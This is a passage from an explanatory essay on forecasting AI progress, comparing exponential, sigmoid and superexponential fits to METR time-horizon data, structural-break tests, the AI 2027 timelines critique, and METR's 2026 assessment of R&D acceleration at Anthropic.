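where Q is cumulative production, c is a constant and w measures how fast producers learn. If Q grows exponentially at rate g, the cost falls exponentially at rate wg. That is the generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. A straight line may therefore last only as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. If growth in production slows, Wright's law predicts slower progress, while a forecaster who looks only at the calendar expects no change.

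Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws in 2013 on nearly the same technologies, and Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. The findings that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes put Wright's law first with Moore's law "not far behind". If production mostly grew exponentially, one would expect a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them gives a forecaster little extra evidence.

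AI progress also depends on effort. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their combined benchmark scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute has grown exponentially, which helps make capability rise in a straight line over time. They estimate that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual pace of 0.55. That estimate has a wide range, from 0.1 to 0.5, but a halt in compute growth could plausibly cut the slope by nearly half.

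### Damped trends and the no-change forecast

The simplest forecast is that the next value will equal the last one. Forecasters use this no-change forecast as a benchmark, since a method that can't beat it adds nothing. It is hard to beat for exchange rates and many other prices, including the price of coal.

A damped trend lies between no change and a full straight line. The forecaster multiplies the growth in each successive period by a factor φ between 0 and 1, so that after h periods the forecast is

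latest value + b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1 and stays at the current level when φ = 0. For values in between, growth fades and total growth approaches bφ/(1 − φ).

The case for damping comes largely from forecasting competitions. In the competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, entrants forecast thousands of time series, mostly from business and economics, whose later values the organisers had held back. Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones, and averages of several forecasts did better than most single methods. Damped trends were among the simple methods that did well, because they avoid the very large errors that come from extending a temporary trend too far. But the winner of the 2018 round was more complicated, combining a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent data more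 weight.

These results come mainly from short-range forecasts of slow-growing series, so they don't establish how much to damp an AI trend, and the forecast is very sensitive to the choice of φ. In the earlier example, which starts from a 12-hour horizon and has one doubling per 131-day period, the undamped trend reaches 167 hours after 16 months. With φ = 0.9, reaching 167 hours takes 22 months. With φ = 0.8, it takes almost five years, and the horizon never exceeds 192 hours. METR's data contain no clear slowdown from which to estimate φ, so a forecaster who damps the trend is relying on experience from other fields.

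### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

Opus 4.6 provides a test of forecasts made ten months earlier, when OpenAI released o3. On METR's current suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. The table compares several forecasts for February 2026 with the 12 hours METR measured. The forecast in the second row is worked backwards from Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029. The last row uses the 143-day doubling time they found for models from 2024.

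| Forecast for February 2026 | Horizon | Shortfall in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change from o3 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 |
| The fitted line, doubling every 207 days | 2.6 hours | 2.2 |
| Growth from o3, doubling every 207 days | 5.5 hours | 1.1 |
| Growth from o3, doubling every 143 days | 8.6 hours | 0.5 |

Every forecast was too low. The fitted line barely beat a forecast of no change, because o3 was already well above the line and later models did not fall back to it. Starting from o3, as a random walk does, halved the error. With a doubling time of 207 days, that forecast was still too low by a factor of 2.2, about the size of the yearly shock that Farmer and Lafond's pattern suggests. This is also a single comparison with an uncertain measurement, and METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts that assume growth from o3. The change of task suite, which made the measured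 trend steeper, may explain part of the shortfall.

Fits to newer data have changed little. A dashboard by Poleg, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the full record and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures of 196 and 131. Some forecasters expected a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth at tenfold a year, a doubling about every 110 days, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

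METR's November 2026 results are a rough check on the three lines in the first table. Starting from 12 hours, the lines reach a 40-hour work week in July 2026, September 2026 and January 2027. According to a second-hand account of the results, recent models have reached about a work week, which would make the 196-day line too slow. But the new suite contains different tasks, and "about a work week" is too vague to choose between the other two lines.

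In late 2025, Ho and colleagues made a straight-line forecast on their own capability scale. They measured growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. In a backtest, they hid all data after September 2024 and extended the earlier trend. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after the cut-off. They had chosen that date as a hard case.

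Their forecast has held up fairly well so far. Growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons doubling every four to five months. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives 8 to 10 hours in February 2026, a little below the 12 hours METR measured. Growth may have sped up since the forecast. If the public scale shows the same acceleration that METR found on Anthropic's internal index, 0.55 units a year is too low.

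The conversion from capability score to time horizon becomes less reliable further into the future. Ho and colleagues convert their 2028 score of 4.4 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula, which gives the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58) for a capability score C, gives about 1,900 hours for the same score. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks of round-the-clock time. Because the horizon grows exponentially with C, a 0.2 increase in the score doubles it, so a small error in a straight capability line becomes a large error in the predicted task length.

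## Curves that bend: levelling off or speeding up without limit

A straight line on a logarithmic chart has a constant doubling time. On a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, the doubling time lengthens until growth stops at a ceiling. On a superexponential curve, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Forecasters have fitted all three shapes to METR's time horizons, and their forecasts of when AI systems will outperform the best programmers range from 2026 to never.

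### Three formulas for the same early data

Let h₀ be the horizon at the start, t the time since then and D the time the first doubling takes. The three curves are

exponential: h = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

sigmoid: h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

superexponential: h = h₀ × (1 − αt/D)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

In the sigmoid, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint or inflection point, when the horizon is half the ceiling. In the third formula, one of many superexponential curves, each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before.

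The table shows hypothetical horizons in hours. All three curves start at one hour and first double in about four months. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 100 hours, and α is 10%.

| Month | Sigmoid | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |

After a year, the highest value is only 1.4 times the lowest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so measurements like that one could not tell the curves apart. Two years later the superexponential curve stands at about 1,900 years of full-time work, and at month 40 it becomes infinite. Its doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the first n of them take

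D × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, this total approaches D/α, or 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

With a sigmoid, the problem is that early data don't determine the ceiling, L, and the midpoint, m, separately. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(−km) × e^(kt), where L and m appear only in the product L × e^(−km). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later therefore leaves the early curve almost unchanged. Raising the ceiling in the table from 100 to 1,000 hours moves the midpoint from month 27 to month 40 but changes the value at month 12 by only 6%.

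A sigmoid falls below the exponential it first resembles by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the midpoint. A single METR measurement can easily be off by a factor of two, which is as large as the gap at the midpoint, so forecasters may not see the bend until growth is well past that point.

### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

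Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid fitted to METR's data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

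The two teams measured error differently. Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, a 20% miss for a model with a two-hour horizon far outweighs the same miss for one with a horizon of a few seconds, so the newest models largely determine where the curve bends.

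Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a cause in it. They suggest that progress in base models, which comes from more data and larger networks, levelled off, and that training models to reason then kept overall progress going. Their formula is

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is base capability, r is reasoning capability, and the two γ values set their scale. Both b and r are sigmoids, and r counts only for models trained to reason. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

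Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying k identical sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints can produce growth that looks exponential. At first the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of one sigmoid. Each time a component sigmoid passes its midpoint, it stops contributing, and the growth rate falls by the rate of one sigmoid. On this view, exponential progress lasts only while researchers keep finding new components as important as reasoning.

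The evidence for the fit is weak, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 204 for their two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. They call the comparison unfair because the methods minimised different errors and the two-part model has more parameters. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and say they are not making a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

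### Later models and the fitted ceiling

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so METR's data give a rough estimate of the ceiling that Ge and colleagues found. On METR's first task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes that August. The horizon at the June inflection point was therefore about two hours, which puts the ceiling at about four hours.

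Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models, had already passed that ceiling. In its January 2026 comparison, METR measured it at 4.8 hours on the same suite. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about three times the ceiling, a gap too large for METR's change of suite to explain. The lower end of its interval, five hours, is also above the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to judge, because its forecast follows METR's exponential until July 2026. That exponential was already too low in February, and it gives a time horizon of about four hours for June 2026. In the model, reasoning would be at half its ceiling at that point, so if base capability had levelled off, the total could at most double, to about eight hours. Second-hand reports of METR's November results put recent models at about a 40-hour work week.

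These misses are evidence against the two fitted ceilings, but not against every sigmoid. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would fit the same measurements about as well as an exponential does. Ge and colleagues were right that the data can't rule out levelling off, but their data also couldn't show where the curve would level off.

### The age of a trend as a forecast

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential ends but objects to forecasters who assume the end has come just as they are writing. Its list of examples starts with Ge and colleagues. It also includes the United Nations, which repeatedly forecast that birth rates would stop falling, and successive World Energy Outlook reports, which predicted that additions of solar power would flatten. Birth rates kept falling and solar additions kept growing. These cases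 were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they show that people can predict a plateau too early for years, but not how often they do.

Some trends do level off, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h after rising through several generations of engine. The post argues that a good engineer could have estimated the limit of the last engine type, and a good economist could have foreseen that no government would pay for the next one.

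For a process that nobody understands, the post recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has already lasted. For a trend of age T, the rule is

P(lasts a further t) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. The average remaining life is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lives.

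The post dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. But METR's data show a faster pace from 2024, and in mid-2026 that pace was about two and a half years old. Its chance of lasting two more years is 2.5/4.5, or 56%. Both figures could be reasonable, since the faster pace could end while growth continues at the older rate. A trend ends when its pace changes, and the rule doesn't predict whether the new pace will be faster or slower.

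Either of two assumptions leads to this formula. One is that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, so every fraction of that life is equally likely to have passed. The trend lasts more than t longer if the elapsed fraction is below T/(T + t), and the probability of that is T/(T + t). In the post's example, a walker comes across a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. The walker's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser, but forecasters often study a trend because it has grown dramatically or they suspect it is about to change.

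The other derivation assumes that a trend has a constant yearly risk of ending, λ, and that every positive value of λ is equally plausible at the outset. A trend with risk λ survives T years with probability e^(−λT), so a long survival makes high values of λ unlikely. Averaging the chance of lasting t more years over the updated probabilities for λ gives T/(T + t) again. Age matters here only as evidence about λ. If a forecaster knew that 10% of such trends end each year, both AI trends would have an 81% chance of lasting two more years, despite their different ages.

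The rule can be badly wrong when we know how long something typically lasts. For example, it gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180. AI may be a similar case, because spending on training has grown much faster than the economy and can't do so indefinitely. So 22% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about chips, budgets or data, but a forecaster who knows about them should revise it.

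### The original AI 2027 timelines curve

The superexponential formula above comes from the research behind *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months.

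Lifland gave a 45% probability to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, 45% to a constant doubling time and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. They disagreed far more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of working time and Lifland's was ten years. The table shows how long the curves take to reach each target, before any of the model's other adjustments.

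| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the target moves the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. That curve passes every possible target by month 45, in December 2028.

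The full model adds the time needed to make the system cheap and fast, subtracts the delay before public release, and assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research. It then runs many simulations with randomly drawn values. Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons why doubling times might shorten. One was that the trend in METR's data had recently sped up, although this was based on few models. Another was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, because a longer project mostly needs more of the same planning and correction of mistakes.

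### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the formula contains a singularity, a point at which the horizon becomes infinite. This happens after a time of D/α, whatever the starting horizon. With the same doubling time and the same α, an AI system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

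AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) replies that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because doubling time should depend on what AI can already do. The arithmetic supports this. A start at 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each of those doublings also takes 10% less time than the one before, the first takes about 16 years and the curve reaches infinity after about 160 years. That answers the objection, although the curve still reaches infinity.

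AI Futures Project argues that the definition of a horizon allows it to be infinite. If an AI system beats people at tasks of every length, its success rate may never fall below 80%, however long the task, and then no finite number describes its horizon. titotal rejects this because an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Lifland and Jurkovic had already noted that the horizon would stay finite, though perhaps extremely long, if success kept falling as tasks got longer. METR's fitted formula can't settle the question, because under it the success rate always approaches zero for long enough tasks, so the formula would not fit a system with an infinite horizon.

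Even if the horizon does become infinite, when it does so depends on α, and the evidence for α's value is thin. Lifland drew on his own coding experience to compare how hard various steps feel. Going from hours to weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and going from weeks to years implied 30% less. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months at 7% and after 13 months at 30%. The original model fixed α at 10% in every simulation. In a revision he dated May 2025, Lifland made α uncertain and let the acceleration begin at longer horizons.

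titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the 11 data points almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The complete *AI 2027* model has nine or more parameters, and titotal argues that so few points can't support them. AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the record. It replies that a forecaster who leaves out an important factor must then adjust for it by intuition, which is less transparent than a number in a model.

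titotal also found a programming error by running the model backwards, which implied that research in 2022 had gone more slowly than it would have without AI. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of software research by about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's estimate, by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between, the code used 3.06 where Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting this error alone delayed the median by nine months.

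The corrections, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. It kept the same superexponential formula, now with a median α of 8%, in a new causal model of AI research. The median for full coding automation in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is three to five years later than in April.

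METR's later results don't clearly favour either shape. For spring 2026, before any research speed-up, the superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of two to three hours, and a constant doubling time gives about two hours. METR's longest measurement was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview on a revised task suite. Progress was faster than both curves, which could mean that the doubling time was shrinking, or that it was constant but shorter than 4.5 months. titotal calculated that Jurkovic's central values, with the original research speed-up added, reached his six-week target in mid-2026. The measured four hours is six doublings short of that target.

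### Ceilings from causes

Forecasters sometimes assume a curve's ceiling instead of estimating it from the data. For their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a sigmoid to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The top score was then about 0.6. They assumed a ceiling of around 2.0 and estimated that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. If the ceiling were below 1.5, AI would never reach the target.

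The number of people who can still catch a disease limits the size of an epidemic, and doctors can estimate that number before the curve bends. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older forum post, looks for similar limits on AI in computing power, algorithms, training data and the slow pace of real-world experiments, any one of which could stop exponential growth. The post concludes that progress will level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who has absorbed all human knowledge.

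It is much safer to claim that limits exist than that they lie near human ability. Commenters pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must be possible. One also expected a sigmoid, but with a ceiling far above human level. A shortage of one input caps progress only if developers can't substitute another, and they have already partly made up for the shortage of human text by training models through trial and error.

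Knowing what drives a trend can still give a forecaster something to check before the curve bends. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in computing power would halve from 2029, because companies could not keep raising their spending at the same rate. Forecasters will be able to check that assumption against investment plans and chip production well before they could test it with a fitted sigmoid. The choice of curve matters less for forecasts of a year or so, because the three curves in the first table are still too close together at month 12 for METR's measurements to distinguish. By month 36 the highest is about 45,000 times the lowest, entirely because of the ceiling and the value of α that the forecaster chose.

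## Detecting a change of pace and forecasting after it

A trend that bends only once is a middle case between a straight line and a superexponential curve. Forecasters who suspect a bend have to decide whether it is real and how much of the older data still helps them predict.

### One line or two

Suppose y is a measure on which steady progress looks straight, such as the logarithm of METR's time horizon or a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The piecewise-linear model is

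y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + e

Here τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards, and the two lines meet at τ. Some versions also let the level jump.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and calculates

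F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the total around the two separate lines, n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients per line (two). Suppose 20 models give S₁ = 4.0 and S₂ = 2.6. Then F = 0.7/0.1625 = 4.3. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would be this large only about 3% of the time.

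The 3% holds only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who searches a chart for the sharpest bend and then tests that date has in effect run many tests and reported the best one. Donald Andrews's 1993 test corrects for this by calculating F for every possible date, usually except those in the first and last 15% of the data, and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold.

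For a shift in an average growth rate, the usual 5% threshold in a large sample is 3.8, and Andrews's is about 8.7. A forecaster who searched for the date but kept the lower threshold would find a break in roughly a third of series that had none. When two coefficients can change, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9, so the example's F of 4.3 would no longer be significant. Trending data and small samples need adjusted thresholds. With 20 models, it is safer to simulate thousands of straight trends and count how often the search yields an F of 4.3 or more.

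Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error for one break, two breaks and so on, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. It needs a minimum number of points in each segment, which is a problem for AI series with only one or two dozen leading models.

Another approach is to penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

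BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. Lower is better. In the example, two lines lower the first term by 8.6. If the forecaster knew the date in advance, the two extra coefficients cost 6.0, and BIC prefers the break. If the forecaster had to estimate the date, it counts as a third extra parameter and raises the cost to 9.0, so BIC narrowly prefers a single line.

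### Why recent breaks are the hardest to confirm

A new slope is hard to measure from a few points close together in time. Suppose a leading model appears every three months, each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, and the pace rises from two doublings a year to four. The standard error of the new slope depends on how many models have appeared since the break.

| Models since the break | Standard error (doublings a year) | Approximate 95% interval for a true slope of 4 |
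|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 3.4 to 4.6 |

With only three models released since the pace doubled, a forecaster can't rule out that it is unchanged. Doubling the number of models cuts the standard error of the estimated pace nearly threefold, because the points are more spread out as well as more numerous. Andrews's test usually can't detect a very recent break, because it leaves out possible breaks in the first and last 15% of the data. With 20 models, that excludes any break with only one or two models after it. The newest models also tend to have the least reliable scores, as METR found when its tasks became too easy for them.

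### Epoch's acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

The estimate of the older pace rests on little data. Only four models in Epoch's table set a new high between March 2022 and April 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The record rose by 1.5 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later, while the confidence interval for GPT-4 spans 18 points. The slow period could therefore partly be a lull after one unusually large advance.

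In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the result more thoroughly by comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks). The curves include a single straight line, a piecewise line with a break selected using BIC, and several that accelerate smoothly. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and forecast the later data, then repeated this after adding each new observation. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, and checked whether leaving out single observations or short stretches of data changed the ranking.

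On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or has been rising gradually.

The split between the two kinds of model also doesn't show what caused the acceleration, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused an acceleration that began in 2024, since early-2025 coding tools slowed the experienced developers in METR's trial.

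WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work under these limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress on other work may have sped up less.

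### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores can't show how fast a company is improving the models it has not released. METR studied this at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR also saw benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

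In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

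The main public evidence of a change of pace comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models. The last few points strongly influence a slope fitted to one year of data.

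The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. If METR picked October 2025 because the trend in scores appeared to change then, the interval also leaves out the effect of using the scores to choose the date.

METR's overall judgement, quoted by the blog thezvi, is broader than the AECI result. METR says Anthropic is "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is METR's subjective judgement, although the blog calls it a confidence interval. Most METR staff on the project shared the central view, but some disagreed.

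A reported disagreement about Anthropic's August risk report shows that a small difference in an estimate can matter a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version had a central estimate just below two but considered a higher value plausible. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Errors as large as those in AECI would make 1.97 indistinguishable from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

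### What the 80% means

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2) and accounts for 40% of the total. If the new pace is actually only 1.3, the same 80% share implies a speedup of about 1.2 (1.3/1.06).

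METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they are hard to interpret. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiment results.

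Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. He distinguishes training compute from research compute, which runs the experiments that test new ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of the second kind. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

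Labour here includes work by AI. Suppose labour and research compute both double, and the pace of progress doubles as a result. With only the extra labour, the pace would rise by 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46). With only the extra compute, it would rise by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points come from having both. Extra labour therefore accounts for 46% of the increase if we add it first and 63% if we add it last.

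If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the whole acceleration depends on AI. Tadepalli's objection is therefore compatible with METR's finding about training compute, but it shows that "80% due to AI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what would have happened without AI. A government considering limits on research compute would want to know how much progress depends on that compute, regardless of why the company bought it.

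According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. A company can't raise its spending ever faster for long, so an acceleration that depends on spending would fade when budgets stop growing so quickly, even if AI continued to help.

### Catching up, one-off gains and the public frontier

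A company behind its competitors can improve faster than they do by adopting methods that already work. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up this way. In November 2025, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 149.9 in Epoch AI's table, 4.1 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

That gap seems too small to explain the whole acceleration. Anthropic estimated its earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year, so growth 1.9 times as fast would add about 12 extra points in a year. If AECI and ECI points are similar in size, closing the 4.1-point gap would account for about a third of those extra points. The share would be larger if competitors had better unreleased models for Anthropic to catch up with.

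METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its recent acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with them may be misleading.

The acceleration could also be a one-off gain. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, lists this as one possible reading, along with benchmarks near their maximum, training aimed at the measures and a shift of compute to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's public models offer some support for a one-off gain. By the company's fit, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it, while the later but less capable Opus 4.7 was only one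 point above. The blog thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, but argues that the newer internal models rule that out. Outsiders can't test this argument thoroughly without the redacted evidence.

The public frontier can advance steadily even when a company's pace changes, because it follows whichever public model is best. Suppose the best company starts at 150 points and gains 14 a year, while a competitor starts at 140 and speeds up from 14 points a year to 24. The frontier would still rise by 14 points a year until the competitor caught up, which would take a year.

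| Month | Best competitor | Accelerating company | Frontier if both release at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| 6 | 157 | 152 | 157 |
| 12 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| 18 | 171 | 176 | 176 |

For the first year the frontier continues at its old pace, although one company is already improving 1.7 times as fast. If that company releases its models six months late, the public frontier doesn't speed up until after month 26. The company's pace after it catches up also helps show why it was improving faster, because growth that came from copying should slow to about the competitor's pace, while growth from faster research can continue.

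Adding companies' revenues together can also create an apparent acceleration that no single company has. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Total growth rises towards tenfold simply because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of revenue over time.

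### Why shifts in the average do most damage

Once forecasters accept that the pace has changed, they still need a forecast. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry traced forecast errors to their possible sources and concluded that shifts in a series' average level or growth rate cause most large, persistent failures. A simple model of a growth rate, g, shows why:

gₜ = μ + ρ(gₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

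Growth tends to return to its average, μ, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly it returns. Suppose μ changes to μ* just after the forecaster's last observation. The forecast for h periods ahead will then be wrong by an average of

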